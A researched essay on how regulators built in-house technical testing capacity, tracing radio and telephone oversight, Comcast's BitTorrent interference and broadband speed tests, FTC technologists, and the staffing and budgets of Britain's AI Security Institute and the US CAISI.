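The Department of Commerce opened a central monitoring station at Grand Island, Nebraska, in 1930, and the department's radio inspectors joined the radio commission in 1932. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced that commission in 1934. By 1936 the FCC had seven monitoring stations, from Massachusetts to California, according to the *Second Annual Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1936).

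An operator at one of these stations measured a broadcaster's frequency by mixing its signal with a reference signal from a quartz-crystal oscillator. This produced a "beat", a tone at the difference between the two frequencies. If the broadcaster was supposed to be at 1,000,000 cycles a second and the reference was exactly there, a beat of 80 cycles a second meant the broadcaster was off by 80. To find out in which direction, the operator raised the reference slightly. If the beat slowed, the broadcaster's frequency was too high. The Bureau of Standards had broadcast standard frequencies from its own station since 1923, so monitoring staff could check their oscillators against those.

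In 1927 the radio commission allowed a station to stray up to 500 cycles from its frequency, and in 1932 it cut the limit to 50. Under the old limit, two stations sharing a frequency could drift 500 cycles in opposite directions, and listeners between them would hear a 1,000-cycle whistle. Under the new limit, they would hear at most a 100-cycle hum, which most home receivers barely reproduced. When staff heard a signal they could not identify, two or more monitoring stations could locate it by taking bearings with directional aerials and finding where the lines crossed.

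These measurements were made without the broadcaster's help and usually without its knowledge. Few people made them. In June 1935 the FCC had 113 field employees for about 51,000 licensed stations, though almost nine-tenths of those were amateur stations. By the late 1940s the FCC also had a laboratory at Laurel, Maryland, where it tested types of radio equipment before approving them, including medical heating machines that interfered with broadcasts.

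### Telephone regulation by accounts

The telephone provision of 1910 was a small part of a railway law. The encyclopedia entry *Mann-Elkins Act* explains that the provision made telephone, telegraph and cable companies common carriers, required to serve the public on reasonable terms under the ICC's supervision. The ICC made the larger companies keep uniform accounts but rarely examined their rates. The accounts showed what AT&T had paid for a switchboard, but not whether a cheaper one would have worked as well or whether another company's telephone would harm the network.

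The law that created the FCC in 1934 left it much stronger in radio than in telephones. *First Annual Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1936) shows that the radio commission's necessary employees moved to the new agency, along with its records and property. The FCC inherited only records from the ICC. The agency started with 233 employees and had 442 a year later. AT&T's research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories, employed several thousand people.

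Congress tried to close some of this gap by ordering an investigation of AT&T. Roosevelt's *White House Statement on the American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1935) announced the order and its $750,000 budget that March. Congress later raised the budget, according to *Time*, to $1,150,000, about as much as the whole FCC had received for its first full year.

Commissioner Paul Walker ran the inquiry under the procedure of a congressional investigation, so AT&T could not call witnesses or cross-examine those who testified. The online History of Computer Communications describes nearly two years of hearings and fact-gathering that ended in June 1937. The staff found that AT&T had earned an average of 10.9 per cent a year on its long-distance business over 22 years. During the inquiry, AT&T cut its night and Sunday long-distance rates and called the reduction voluntary.

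According to Time's *Faults Found*, Walker's proposed report of 1938, which ran to about 1,100 pages, concluded that AT&T's accounting methods and its dealings with Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary, made its costs far too high. Walker thought telephone rates could fall by about a quarter. He wanted the government to regulate Western Electric's prices and require competitive bidding for equipment.

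AT&T published a point-by-point rebuttal and lobbied the other commissioners. The final report, in June 1939, dropped or softened much of Walker's criticism. The company had a fair complaint about procedure, because Walker's figure of a quarter was never tested under cross-examination, which might have exposed mistakes in the staff's estimates. But the investigation gave the government detailed evidence from inside the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries), and Justice Department lawyers used it when they sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

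The inquiry was mostly about money, and the FCC didn't follow it with a comparable permanent technical staff. In its *Fifth Annual Report* (1939), the FCC complained of a "pressing need" for enough people. The technology was also changing quickly. A year earlier, the FCC had reported that one new system let a single pair of open wires carry 16 telephone channels.

### Hush-A-Phone

AT&T's published terms of service, or "tariffs", prohibited customers from attaching anything to their telephones unless the company had supplied it. The company argued that a badly made device could endanger workers or spoil other people's calls. Nobody outside the industry could easily check this claim, and the ban also protected AT&T from competition.

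The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. Its manufacturer had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 were in use. Telephone companies told sellers and customers that the tariffs forbade it, and some distributors stopped selling it. In December 1948 the manufacturer complained to the FCC.

The FCC held hearings in January 1950, issued an initial decision in AT&T's favor in February 1951 and heard arguments that November. It then took more than four years to issue essentially the same decision as final, in December 1955. The FCC found that the cup did no physical harm to the telephone companies' equipment. It rejected as "largely conjectural" AT&T's claim that the cup's weight and shape would lead people to leave telephones off the hook. But when a caller pressed the cup to his face, the person at the other end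 heard a slightly distorted voice that was up to 13 decibels quieter, which at worst left about one-twentieth of the normal sound power. The FCC called this a "public detriment" and upheld the ban.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the FCC's decision in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956). The judges found no evidence of harm to the telephone system, since the quieter voice affected only the two people on the call. AT&T had agreed that a caller could get the same privacy by cupping a hand over the mouthpiece, which might distort the voice even more. The court also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a rival had to wait for the FCC's permission.

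The case didn't require advanced engineering. The FCC had the relevant measurement but mistakenly treated a muffled voice on one call as damage to the network. One of the manufacturer's experts, the acoustics specialist Leo Beranek, had designed its newer model, so he wasn't neutral either.

### Carterfone

In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not harm its workers, its equipment or other customers. AT&T's revised tariff, filed that April, allowed less than the order required. It still prohibited devices with a direct electrical connection to the network and devices that linked a telephone line to another communications system. The FCC let the tariff take effect and for years cited it when people asked about attachments.

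In 1959 Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, began selling the Carterfone, which let someone on a telephone talk to someone on a mobile radio. An operator at the radio's base station placed an ordinary telephone handset in the device's cradle, and sound and magnetic induction carried the conversation between the two systems without a wire joining them. A voice-operated circuit switched on the radio transmitter when the telephone caller spoke and switched the radio back to receiving when the caller stopped. Carter had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966, although telephone companies warned customers that they could lose service for using one.

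Thomas Carter, who made the Carterfone, sued AT&T under the antitrust laws. The court sent the technical questions to the FCC because of the agency's "special competence", though the FCC had let the tariff stand for nine years without ruling on whether it was lawful. After a hearing, the FCC's examiner found that the Carterfone had no material adverse effect on the network. He thought the telephone companies should let people use it, but he wanted to keep the general ban on outside devices because others might do serious harm.

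The FCC went further in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). AT&T had argued that it needed control of every part of the system, because outside equipment would divide responsibility for faults and its makers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC replied that the telephone companies could publish reasonable standards and change them when the network changed, and that owners of outdated devices would have to alter them or stop using them. It struck down the ban on outside equipment and ruled that the ban had been unlawful from the start, because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. The FCC said it did not matter that the companies might not have known the Carterfone was harmless, since they had prohibited it without regard to its effects.

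This was a good decision about who should have to prove harm, but it was weaker as a technical finding. Neither the 1956 judgment nor the 1968 decision mentions a test by the FCC's laboratory, and the commissioners dismissed the wider risk to the network mainly because AT&T had not demonstrated it.

AT&T then wrote new tariffs that let customers connect their own equipment, but only through a protective device supplied by the telephone company. According to an FCC order, the tariffs also required the company to provide and maintain the equipment that sent control signals through the network. Customers complained that this kept much of the old restriction in place. The FCC ruled that the signalling rule did not conflict with Carterfone, and ordered technical conferences on whether customers could safely provide the signalling equipment themselves.

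### What the outside engineers found

Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC bureau responsible for telephones from 1963, later described its dealings with AT&T as "truly a symbiotic relationship" (History of Computer Communications, *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*). Long-distance rates were falling, and the FCC protected AT&T from competitors. After the Carterfone decision, his bureau wanted technical advice from outside AT&T. In June 1969 the FCC hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up a panel under Lewis Billig, an engineer at the non-profit research firm MITRE. The panel reported a year later.

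The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) supported AT&T's claim that uncontrolled connections to the existing telephone network would be harmful, and found a sound technical basis for the company's limits on customers' signals. But it also found that the telephone companies could describe the possible harms clearly enough for people of ordinary technical ability to avoid them. Harm could be prevented either by AT&T's protective devices or by a programme of published standards, with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance.

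*Transmission and Protection Considerations*, a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' report, shows how the Academy checked the limits. Long-distance systems sent many calls through the same amplifiers. If signals were too weak, random noise drowned them out, and if they were too strong, the amplifiers distorted them and calls interfered with each other. The best balance was a long-run average of −16 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) per channel. Because people on a call take turns and some channels are always idle, a signal could be twice as powerful (3 decibels stronger) while it was being sent. Another decibel allowed for losses after the local exchange. The limit at the exchange was therefore −16 + 3 + 1 = −12 dBm, or about 0.06 of a milliwatt, which matched the tariff.

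Signals above the normal voice range could leak into neighbouring wires that carried radio programmes to transmitters. Those wires could tolerate noise of −47 dBm. From this the panel subtracted 10 decibels for differences in measurement and a safety margin, 3 in case several customers caused trouble at once, and 25 for the effect of equalising the line. It then added 69 for the strength a signal lost as it leaked across. The result, −16 dBm, again matched the tariff.

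A faulty customer device might put 110 volts on a telephone wire, and the line's safety equipment usually would not respond to that voltage. This endangered workers, who spliced cables with bare hands and might handle 2,700 pairs of wires in a single cable. The network also used a tone of 2,600 cycles a second to control calls, so a similar tone from a customer's machine could cut off a call or cause a billing error.

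The panel also noticed that customers sending computer data, unlike those talking on the telephone, had a reason to send an excessively strong signal, since it could reduce their own errors while harming other customers' service. The network had no limiters or filters to prevent this.

The panel was not fully independent. Its 15 members included an AT&T assistant vice president and a vice president of Bell Laboratories, alongside engineers from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and other organisations. It based its conclusions on papers and briefings from others, some of which included new research done at its request. Its calculations started from AT&T's network designs, so they showed that the limits suited the network AT&T had built, but not that AT&T had to build it that way. Still, this was the first time the FCC had commissioned a broad outside examination of the claim, 21 years after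 the Hush-A-Phone complaint and 36 years after the FCC began regulating telephones.

### Registration

The FCC set up a joint board of federal and state commissioners to consider a certification programme. Many state regulators opposed one, partly because they feared that local rates would rise if telephone companies lost equipment rentals. In April 1973 their national association and 17 state commissions published a study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment. They had to ask AT&T for the data, and History of Computer Communications notes that AT&T hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision. The study also couldn't show how often customers' equipment failed, or whether AT&T's equipment did any better, because it covered only cases where customers' equipment had caused trouble.

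The FCC adopted its registration rules in 1975. North Carolina's utility commission and others challenged them, and a federal appeals court upheld them in *North Carolina Utilities Commission* (1977). The court noted that the telephone companies themselves bought a substantial share of their equipment from independent manufacturers, so outside manufacture could hardly be dangerous in itself.

Registration was a form of type approval. A manufacturer, or a laboratory it hired, put samples through drops, vibration and electrical surges, and then checked that they did not send out dangerous voltages or excessive signals. The manufacturer sent the results to the FCC, which reviewed them and issued a registration number. Like drug and aviation regulators, the FCC mostly judged measurements made by others. Customers could plug a registered product into a standard socket without a protective device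 from the telephone company.

Over the following years, millions of people connected their own telephones, answering machines and modems without causing the widespread damage AT&T had warned about. This supports the panel's view that standards could control the danger, though it doesn't prove that the network would have survived without the standards.

### Britain's Post Office

In Britain, the government employed the experts itself. A court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a telegraph, which brought it under the Post Office's monopoly. The Post Office licensed private companies at first, took over the trunk lines in 1896 and ran nearly all local service from 1912. Its engineers planned the network and had a research station at Dollis Hill in London, so they did not have to rely on a private company to learn what a strong signal would do to a cable.

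But the engineers worked for the Post Office, which ran the network, rented telephones to its customers, decided what else they could connect, and had the same reasons as AT&T to keep other suppliers out. A British inventor with a harmless device had no separate regulator to appeal to. In 1981 Parliament separated telecommunications from the Post Office and opened the way for other suppliers. An independent approvals board began work in 1982, five years after American registration took full effect. Britain was slower than the United States to let outside equipment onto the network, even though the Post Office had far more technical competence than the FCC.

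### Fewer engineers

According to an engineers' group quoted by Radio World, the FCC had 720 engineers among its 1,380 employees (52 per cent) in 1948, and 273 among 1,899 (14 per cent) around 2010. A Government Accountability Office audit covers a shorter period and shows the number of engineers falling from 310 in 2003 to 280 in 2008. Engineers remained the same share of the workforce, according to the Benton Foundation's summary of the audit, so the whole agency was shrinking. The number of economists also fell, from 63 to 54.

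Much of the long decline in the FCC's engineering staff came in waves of retirements. RCR Wireless' *FCC needs more engineers* describes heavy hiring after the Second World War, then retirements in the early 1970s, when the FCC was working out how to certify telephone equipment. The replacements were reaching retirement age around 2001, and the FCC's chairman worried about losing their knowledge of past decisions.

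Commissioners also lost a guaranteed source of technical advice. A 1952 law let each of them appoint an engineering assistant, but in 1982 Congress replaced this with a right to three professional assistants, who could all be lawyers. A Senate report on a later bill supported letting each commissioner appoint an engineer or computer scientist again.

The agency probably lost less competence than the headcount suggests. Engineers in 1948 took many measurements by hand that were later automated, and many of the added staff handled consumer complaints, competition and licence auctions, work that hardly existed in 1948. But an agency with fewer engineers has fewer people who can tell when a company's technical claim needs checking.

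### Dates from June 1910

Both columns start from the laws of June 1910.

| Milestone | Radio | Telephone |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist | Ship radio inspectors, 1911: 1 year | FCC telephone engineers, by 1936: up to 26 years |
| Own testing facility | Bureau of Standards radio laboratories, by 1921: within 11 years; Grand Island, 1930: 20 years | None used in the equipment disputes before 1970 |
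| First decision on its own measurement | Uncertain; probably early checks of ships' transmitters | None in those disputes; outside panel reported in 1970: 60 years |
| Able to refuse | Station licences, 1927: 17 years | Equipment registration, 1977: 67 years |

Counted from the FCC's opening in 1934, the telephone lags are 36 years to the outside panel and 43 to registration. In the meantime, customers' equipment was still checked, because AT&T decided what they could connect.

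## The internet, 1995–2023: late hiring and measurement by outsiders

In April 1995 the American government retired the internet backbone it had paid for and left the traffic to private companies. Nobody needed a regulator's approval to open a website or sell an internet connection, so officials had little reason to build laboratories to test them. Over the next 15 years, users, journalists and university researchers did much of the measuring, a job public laboratories had done for electricity meters and aircraft engines.

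### Why no agency owned the problem

Congress and the FCC deliberately regulated the internet lightly. In 1996 Congress made it federal policy to keep the internet a competitive free market with little government control. In 2005 the FCC moved telephone companies' broadband lines into the same lightly regulated legal category as cable internet. It also published principles, including one that customers could run the applications they chose, subject to "reasonable network management". Its chairman said at the time that the principles were not enforceable.

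Several agencies shared the authority that remained. The FCC oversaw the companies that carried the traffic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices and unfair competition, oversaw websites and most other online businesses. Britain had separate regulators for communications, competition and privacy. If an internet provider secretly slowed a rival's video service, a complaint could go to any of them.

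The services also kept changing. A maker of electricity meters had to report changes to an approved design, but an internet company could alter its software overnight, for some customers and not others, without launching anything an inspector could examine. In 2007, for example, customers of the cable company Comcast reported that it was disrupting Lotus Notes, an office email program. The disruption apparently stopped after people discussed it in public.

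### Closing the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of technical advice, five months after the backbone went private. It had created the office in 1972, after members complained that they had to rely on experts from the same executive agencies whose programmes they were supposed to judge. The office produced about 750 assessments and other papers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) puts the office's budget at $21.3 million in its last full year and its legal limit at 143 staff. Newspapers reported about 200 jobs, probably because they included contractors.

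The office closed on 29 September 1995, during a drive to shrink the government. Critics said that it duplicated other agencies' work and produced reports too slowly to keep up with legislation.

With the closure, Congress lost a staff who could explain a technology to its members, just as they were rewriting the country's communications law. The government didn't lose any ability to test the internet, because the office advised Congress rather than regulators and the law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. A replacement grew slowly at the General Accounting Office, later renamed the Government Accountability Office, which took up technology assessment in 2002 and had completed 16 assessments by 2019. That year it opened a dedicated office and planned to increase the number of analysts from 49 to 140.

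### How a barbershop singer caught Comcast

Robb Topolski had worked on computer networks for 25 years, and his job had included checking that products followed technical standards. When he tried to share his collection of old barbershop quartet recordings over Gnutella, a network for exchanging files directly between users' computers, he couldn't upload any of them. In *Network Management and Consumer Expectations*, Topolski (2008) told the FCC how he had tracked down the cause.

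Two computers exchanging a file normally keep a connection open. If something goes badly wrong, one sends the other a "reset", a short message telling it to close the connection. Topolski recorded the traffic reaching his computer and found resets that he could not explain. They appeared when the uploading computer was on Comcast's network but not when it was on another company's. He published his results online in 2007.

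In August 2007 a spokesman for Comcast, then the second-largest internet provider in the US, said the company wasn't blocking or slowing any application. The Associated Press then ran its own tests around the country and reported in October that Comcast was interfering. The AP story, printed in the Daily Herald as *Comcast accused of interference*, compares the practice to a telephone operator breaking into a call and imitating each speaker's voice to say goodbye.

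Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights advocacy group, produced the most careful proof. They recorded the traffic at both ends of a connection. Each computer received resets that seemed to come from the other, but neither had sent them, so something in between must have forged them. The researchers repeated the test on Comcast accounts in California and Oregon. They also tested several other internet providers to rule out another company as the cause, and found that only connections into Comcast's network were jammed.

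Comcast now admitted the practice but said it acted only when a neighbourhood's lines were congested. The outsiders' tests contradicted this too. The EFF researchers had sent a small file after leaving their line idle for a day, and the resets came just as they did after much heavier use. Topolski got similar results at all hours and every day of the week. In July 2008 Comcast conceded that its equipment acted regardless of congestion or the time of day.

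Topolski worked out roughly where the equipment was. Every packet carries a counter that falls by one at each router. In 18 interrupted tests, the counter showed that the packet had already passed four routers and was on its way out of Comcast's network. The equipment therefore seemed to serve a much wider area than one neighbourhood, so it could cut off people whose own lines were not busy.

### What the FCC did with the tests

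Two campaign groups, Free Press and Public Knowledge, filed a complaint against Comcast on 1 November 2007, and more than 20,000 people sent their own. The FCC asked Comcast for an explanation in January, held public hearings at Harvard and Stanford, and ruled against the company on 1 August 2008 by three votes to two. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008) relies throughout on other people's measurements and on Comcast's admissions.

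Those measurements differed widely. Comcast said it cut off about 10 per cent of its customers' uploads to file-sharing networks. Topolski found about 40 per cent for BitTorrent, the most popular network, while the Max Planck Institute in Germany found between 20 and 80 per cent, depending on the time of day. The FCC could rule the method unreasonable without an exact figure, but it couldn't say with any confidence how many customers Comcast had affected.

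Commissioner McDowell, one of the two dissenters, wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Robert M. McDowell* that the FCC "does not know what Comcast did or did not do". He complained that the evidence consisted of three apparently unsigned statements, some press reports and a conflicting statement from a Comcast employee. He asked why the FCC hadn't investigated for itself, as it did in radio cases, where its staff took field measurements. He also noted that none of the five commissioners had an engineering degree.

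McDowell was too hard on the evidence. The EFF's test was well designed and easy to repeat, and Comcast had admitted the central fact three weeks before the vote. But he was right that the FCC should have run its own tests. Topolski, who wanted the opposite result, made a similar point. As an amateur radio operator, he saw the case as a jamming complaint, and the FCC usually handled those well. He warned that this kind of interference was nearly impossible to detect and that somebody needed a way to monitor it.

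Better measurements would not have settled why Comcast disrupted BitTorrent. People were starting to use BitTorrent to distribute films legally, which competed with Comcast's own video service and gave the company a reason to interfere. McDowell replied that Comcast had left YouTube and other video sites alone.

The FCC ordered Comcast to disclose its methods within 30 days and stop using them by the end of the year, a deadline Comcast had already promised to meet. It did not fine the company. It then asked the public to help watch for violations. EFF (2008) welcomed the request and was already building a tool that would let ordinary users test their connections.

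In April 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the order. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Comcast v. FCC* that Congress had not given the FCC authority over how Comcast managed its network. The outsiders' evidence had been good enough to change what Comcast did, but the FCC had no legal power to act on it.

### Measuring broadband from people's homes

Connection speed was an easier subject because internet companies advertised a number that a regulator could check. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, was the first to check it. In 2008 it hired SamKnows, a small British measurement company, to put testing devices in about 1,600 volunteers' homes. By April 2009 the average connection ran at 4.1 megabits a second, while the average advertised speed was 7.1.

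The FCC hired the same company, SamKnows, in 2010. The agency already offered a speed test on its website, but such tests are an unreliable way to check a provider's service. An old computer or a weak wireless signal can affect the result, and people are more likely to run a test when something seems wrong. SamKnows therefore sent each volunteer a small router that tested the line automatically at all hours.

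More than 75,000 people volunteered. SamKnows grouped them by provider, type of connection, region and speed, and chose enough from each group for the sample to resemble the country's broadband customers. Where a group was too small, the provider emailed suitable customers to ask for more volunteers. The FCC's *Measuring Broadband America Technical Appendix* (2011) records that SamKnows shipped more than 9,000 devices and got usable results from about 6,800 of them for March 2011. The volunteers were customers of 13 companies that together supplied about 86 per cent of American home broadband lines.

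The testers also had to find out what speed each volunteer was paying for, but only 51 per cent of them knew. SamKnows asked the companies to confirm the speed each selected volunteer had bought, compared the companies' answers with the test results and moved some volunteers to a different speed category.

The devices measured download and upload speeds, averaged over several seconds so that a short burst did not inflate the result. They also measured latency, the time between sending a packet to a nearby server and receiving the reply, and how well the line handled web pages, internet calls and video. The FCC's *Measuring Broadband America* (2011) gives these averages for weekdays from 7 to 11 p.m., when the networks were busiest.

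| Type of connection | Download speed, share of advertised | Upload speed, share of advertised | Latency (thousandths of a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone line (DSL) | 82% | 95% | 44 |
| Cable | 93% | 108% | 28 |
| Fibre to the home | 114% | 112% | 17 |

Individual companies delivered between 54 and 114 per cent of their advertised download speeds. The FCC stressed that most were much closer to their claims than they had been in early 2009. In *FCC Study Shows Many ISPs Fail to Deliver Advertised Broadband Speeds* (2011), Free Press's research director praised Comcast and two others but said that companies including Cablevision and AT&T were failing to deliver what people paid for. Both readings fit the figures, since the average can improve while some customers still get about half the advertised speed.

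After the results came out, the companies' average evening download speed rose from 87 per cent of the advertised speed to 96 per cent in April 2012, when the FCC repeated the tests. Publicity probably caused some of the improvement, although the companies were also upgrading their networks for other reasons. The programme continued, and the FCC's *Twelfth Measuring Broadband America Fixed Broadband Report* covers tests from late 2021.

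The internet companies helped decide the testing method and the sampling plan. During recruitment they did not know which customers had volunteered, but they learned many of the names later, when SamKnows asked them to confirm what speed those customers had bought. A dishonest company could then have given the test homes better service. But all 13 companies signed a code of conduct, and SamKnows worked for the FCC rather than for them, so the measurement was close to independent.

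The study did not cover traffic shaping, in which a provider treats some kinds of traffic differently from others. The FCC could now tell whether Comcast's lines were as fast as advertised, but it could not have used these devices to tell whether the company was singling out file-sharing again.

### The Federal Trade Commission hires technologists

The FTC had dealt with a new medium before the internet. When false advertising spread on the radio in the 1930s, it asked for copies of the advertisements and for samples and formulas of the products, and consulted scientists at the FDA and the Public Health Service. The FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission* (2023) presents that episode as a model of adaptation. But the FTC had no equivalent agency to ask how a website collected its visitors' data.

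In November 2010 the FTC named its first chief technologist, Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. He and three of the next four people in the job came from universities, and none stayed much longer than two years. Professors on leave could bring current knowledge, and the FTC would have struggled to hire people with that knowledge permanently, but each left soon after learning how the agency worked.

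The FTC soon made some measurements of its own. In 2012 its staff tested 400 apps for children and found that 59 per cent sent information from the device to the developer or another company, while only 20 per cent disclosed anything about their privacy practices. In 2015 the agency opened an Office of Technology Research and Investigation to do more of this work.

The FTC still relied on outsiders for some of its biggest cases. Google had told people who used Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block Google's tracking cookies, small files that advertisers use to follow people between websites. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, discovered that Google was bypassing those settings and published his findings in February 2012. That August, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle the FTC's charges.

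The FTC created its Office of Technology in February 2023, more than twelve years after hiring Felten. According to FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology*, the office was supposed to double the number of technologists at the agency. They would work with lawyers on investigations, such as examining a company's claims about an AI product or working out how a business gathered and sold people's locations. The FTC said it had too many technical cases to keep hiring experts one case at a time. No statute requires the office to exist, so a later commission can shrink it without asking Congress.

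### Britain and Europe

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority started building a data unit in 2018, and within a few years the unit employed several dozen data scientists, engineers and other specialists. In its first years, the unit relied mainly on the authority's existing powers to demand information. A new law that took effect in January 2025 let the authority order the largest technology companies to run a test or demonstration and hand over the results. In October 2025, the authority brought parts of Google's and Apple's businesses under the new regime.

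The European Commission opened its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville in April 2023, within its existing research service and with a few dozen staff. The centre supports the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines. Under the Act, the Commission can require the largest services to explain their algorithms and give it access to their data. These services also pay a fee towards the cost of supervision.

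The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025. It fined the social network X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The Commission could decide these issues without measuring how X's algorithm chose what people saw.

### Was slowness a reasonable policy?

McDowell made the best case for leaving the internet alone. He called it the greatest free-market success story in history and credited engineers, who had settled their disputes by negotiation. Comcast and BitTorrent's developer did reach an agreement before the FCC ruled. He argued that networks have to treat some traffic differently, because people don't notice a one-second delay in an email but do notice it in a video. He feared that the FCC's order would slow the internet for 95 per cent of customers.

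The general argument is strong. In the 1990s nobody knew which online services would matter, and an approval process might have protected the established firms, as AT&T's control over telephone attachments did. But McDowell's specific prediction was wrong for Comcast. The company switched to a system that ignored the type of application, and in 2011 even Free Press thought the system performed well.

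A government can decide not to regulate a technology and still employ people who understand it. The speed tests, for example, did not restrict what anyone could sell. Technologists can also help an agency remove rules that no longer make sense. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) argues for hiring more of them for roughly these reasons, although both authors work for an AI company that would benefit from more flexible rules.

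Without such staff, regulators depended on outsiders to notice problems and prove them. This worked with Comcast because anyone with a broadband connection could see the resets. On a social network, the company controls most of the evidence. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising with data from volunteers. The company cited its privacy obligations to the FTC, and an FTC official replied that the agency's order did not prevent research in the public interest. The FTC had no comparable project of its own to continue the work.

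### The dates

Both columns count from April 1995, when private companies took over the American backbone.

| Milestone | Broadband (FCC) | Online services (FTC) |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist | Already employed | First chief technologist, November 2010: 15 years |
| Own testing facility | Contractor's devices in homes, by March 2011: nearly 16 years | Staff able to test apps, by December 2012: 17 years |
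| First decision on its own measurement | None in the Comcast case; published speed results, August 2011: 16 years | Uncertain; the 2012 app tests led to a published study |
| Able to refuse a product before sale | No such power | No such power |

The FTC may have employed technically trained investigators before Felten, so the date given for its first technical hire could be somewhat late. The European centre opened 28 years after the internet backbone passed to private operators, but only five months after the Digital Services Act came into force.

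## Frontier AI, 2023–2026: the people, money and computing of public testing bodies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Britain announced a government taskforce on the technology less than five months later, and the United States and the European Union had also created offices for it within fourteen months of the release. None of the older technologies got a specialist public body so soon. Counting from ChatGPT's release makes governments look a little quicker than they were, because OpenAI had been selling access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020.

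An AI testing body needs unusually skilled staff because a model's abilities are hard to measure. A model's score on a list of questions can badly understate what it can do with better instructions, more time or a set of software tools. Finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning, because the model may have reached an answer by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. Most people who are good at this work learned it at the companies that build the models, or in a few university groups and nonprofits.

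### Britain's taskforce

The British government announced its Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies that built foundation models. Hogarth later wrote that when he arrived, the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience.

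By early September he had recruited Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, as research director. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI that autumn. The taskforce tracked its growth by its researchers' total years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 at the end of October. The measure is odd because a few senior people can supply most of the years, but it does show that the taskforce was hiring experts rather than generalists. It also paid outside organisations, including the security firm Trail of Bits, to start work while its own team was still small.

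The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, soon joined as a research director. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff, well over twice the number of doctors the FDA had to review all new American drugs when Frances Kelsey joined it. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and it had more than 100 technical staff that year.

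### How Britain hired them

Ordinary civil service pay would have made this very difficult, so UK AISI offered a "technical talent allowance" on top of the normal salary in its 2025 job advertisements. The allowance raised a junior specialist's pay from a base of £35,720 to at least £65,000, and pay at the most senior level from £68,770 to £145,000.

The civil service's hiring rules also help a new technical body by letting a department make temporary appointments of up to two years, or borrow people on secondment, without the usual open competition. An academic can therefore work for the government without giving up a university career. The Federal Trade Commission recruited its first chief technologists in much the same way, and they repeatedly left after about two years.

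Pay alone can't explain Britain's success. A salary of £145,000 is about $193,000 at recent exchange rates, almost exactly the ordinary American federal ceiling and far below what leading AI companies offer. Britain probably gained more from having money available at the start, a chair with direct access to the prime minister, and Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. Researchers could also expect to study unreleased models without working for the companies that made them. It's hard to say how much each mattered, because they all arrived within a few months of each other.

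UK AISI's budget in 2025 was about £66 million a year (roughly $88 million). The institute also advertised access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but that figure is the cost of national machines it shares with many other researchers. It included a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh that the government had cancelled in 2024 and revived in 2025. It is more useful to know that Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced AI chips, opened in full in July 2025.

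### An American institute without an appropriation

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute at the start of November 2023, while Britain was hosting an international AI safety summit. It put the institute inside NIST, formerly the Bureau of Standards, which had 122 years of experience in measurement but little in frontier AI. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial reference page, the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was appointed in February 2024 and the first $10 million came in March. So the institute had no budget of its own for about four months, whereas Britain had announced £100 million before choosing a chair.

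Kelly had been an economic adviser in the White House. Elham Tabassi, a longtime NIST researcher, became chief technology officer, and Paul Christiano became head of AI safety in April 2024. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, then left in 2021 to found a nonprofit research centre.

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to IFP, the centre has about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million of this. The other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan, spread evenly over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. When the loan runs out, the centre will lose a third of its 2026 funding unless Congress replaces it.

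*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In November the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counted only CAISI's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer's ratio is based on $15 million. They imply similar budgets for UK AISI, about $80 million and just under $90 million, and its actual budget lies between the two.

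IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it spent the same share of its government budget on this as Britain does. That looks too high. American federal spending is about four times British public spending, so scaling up Britain's £66 million gives a figure closer to $350 million, which is still more than twenty times what CAISI has.

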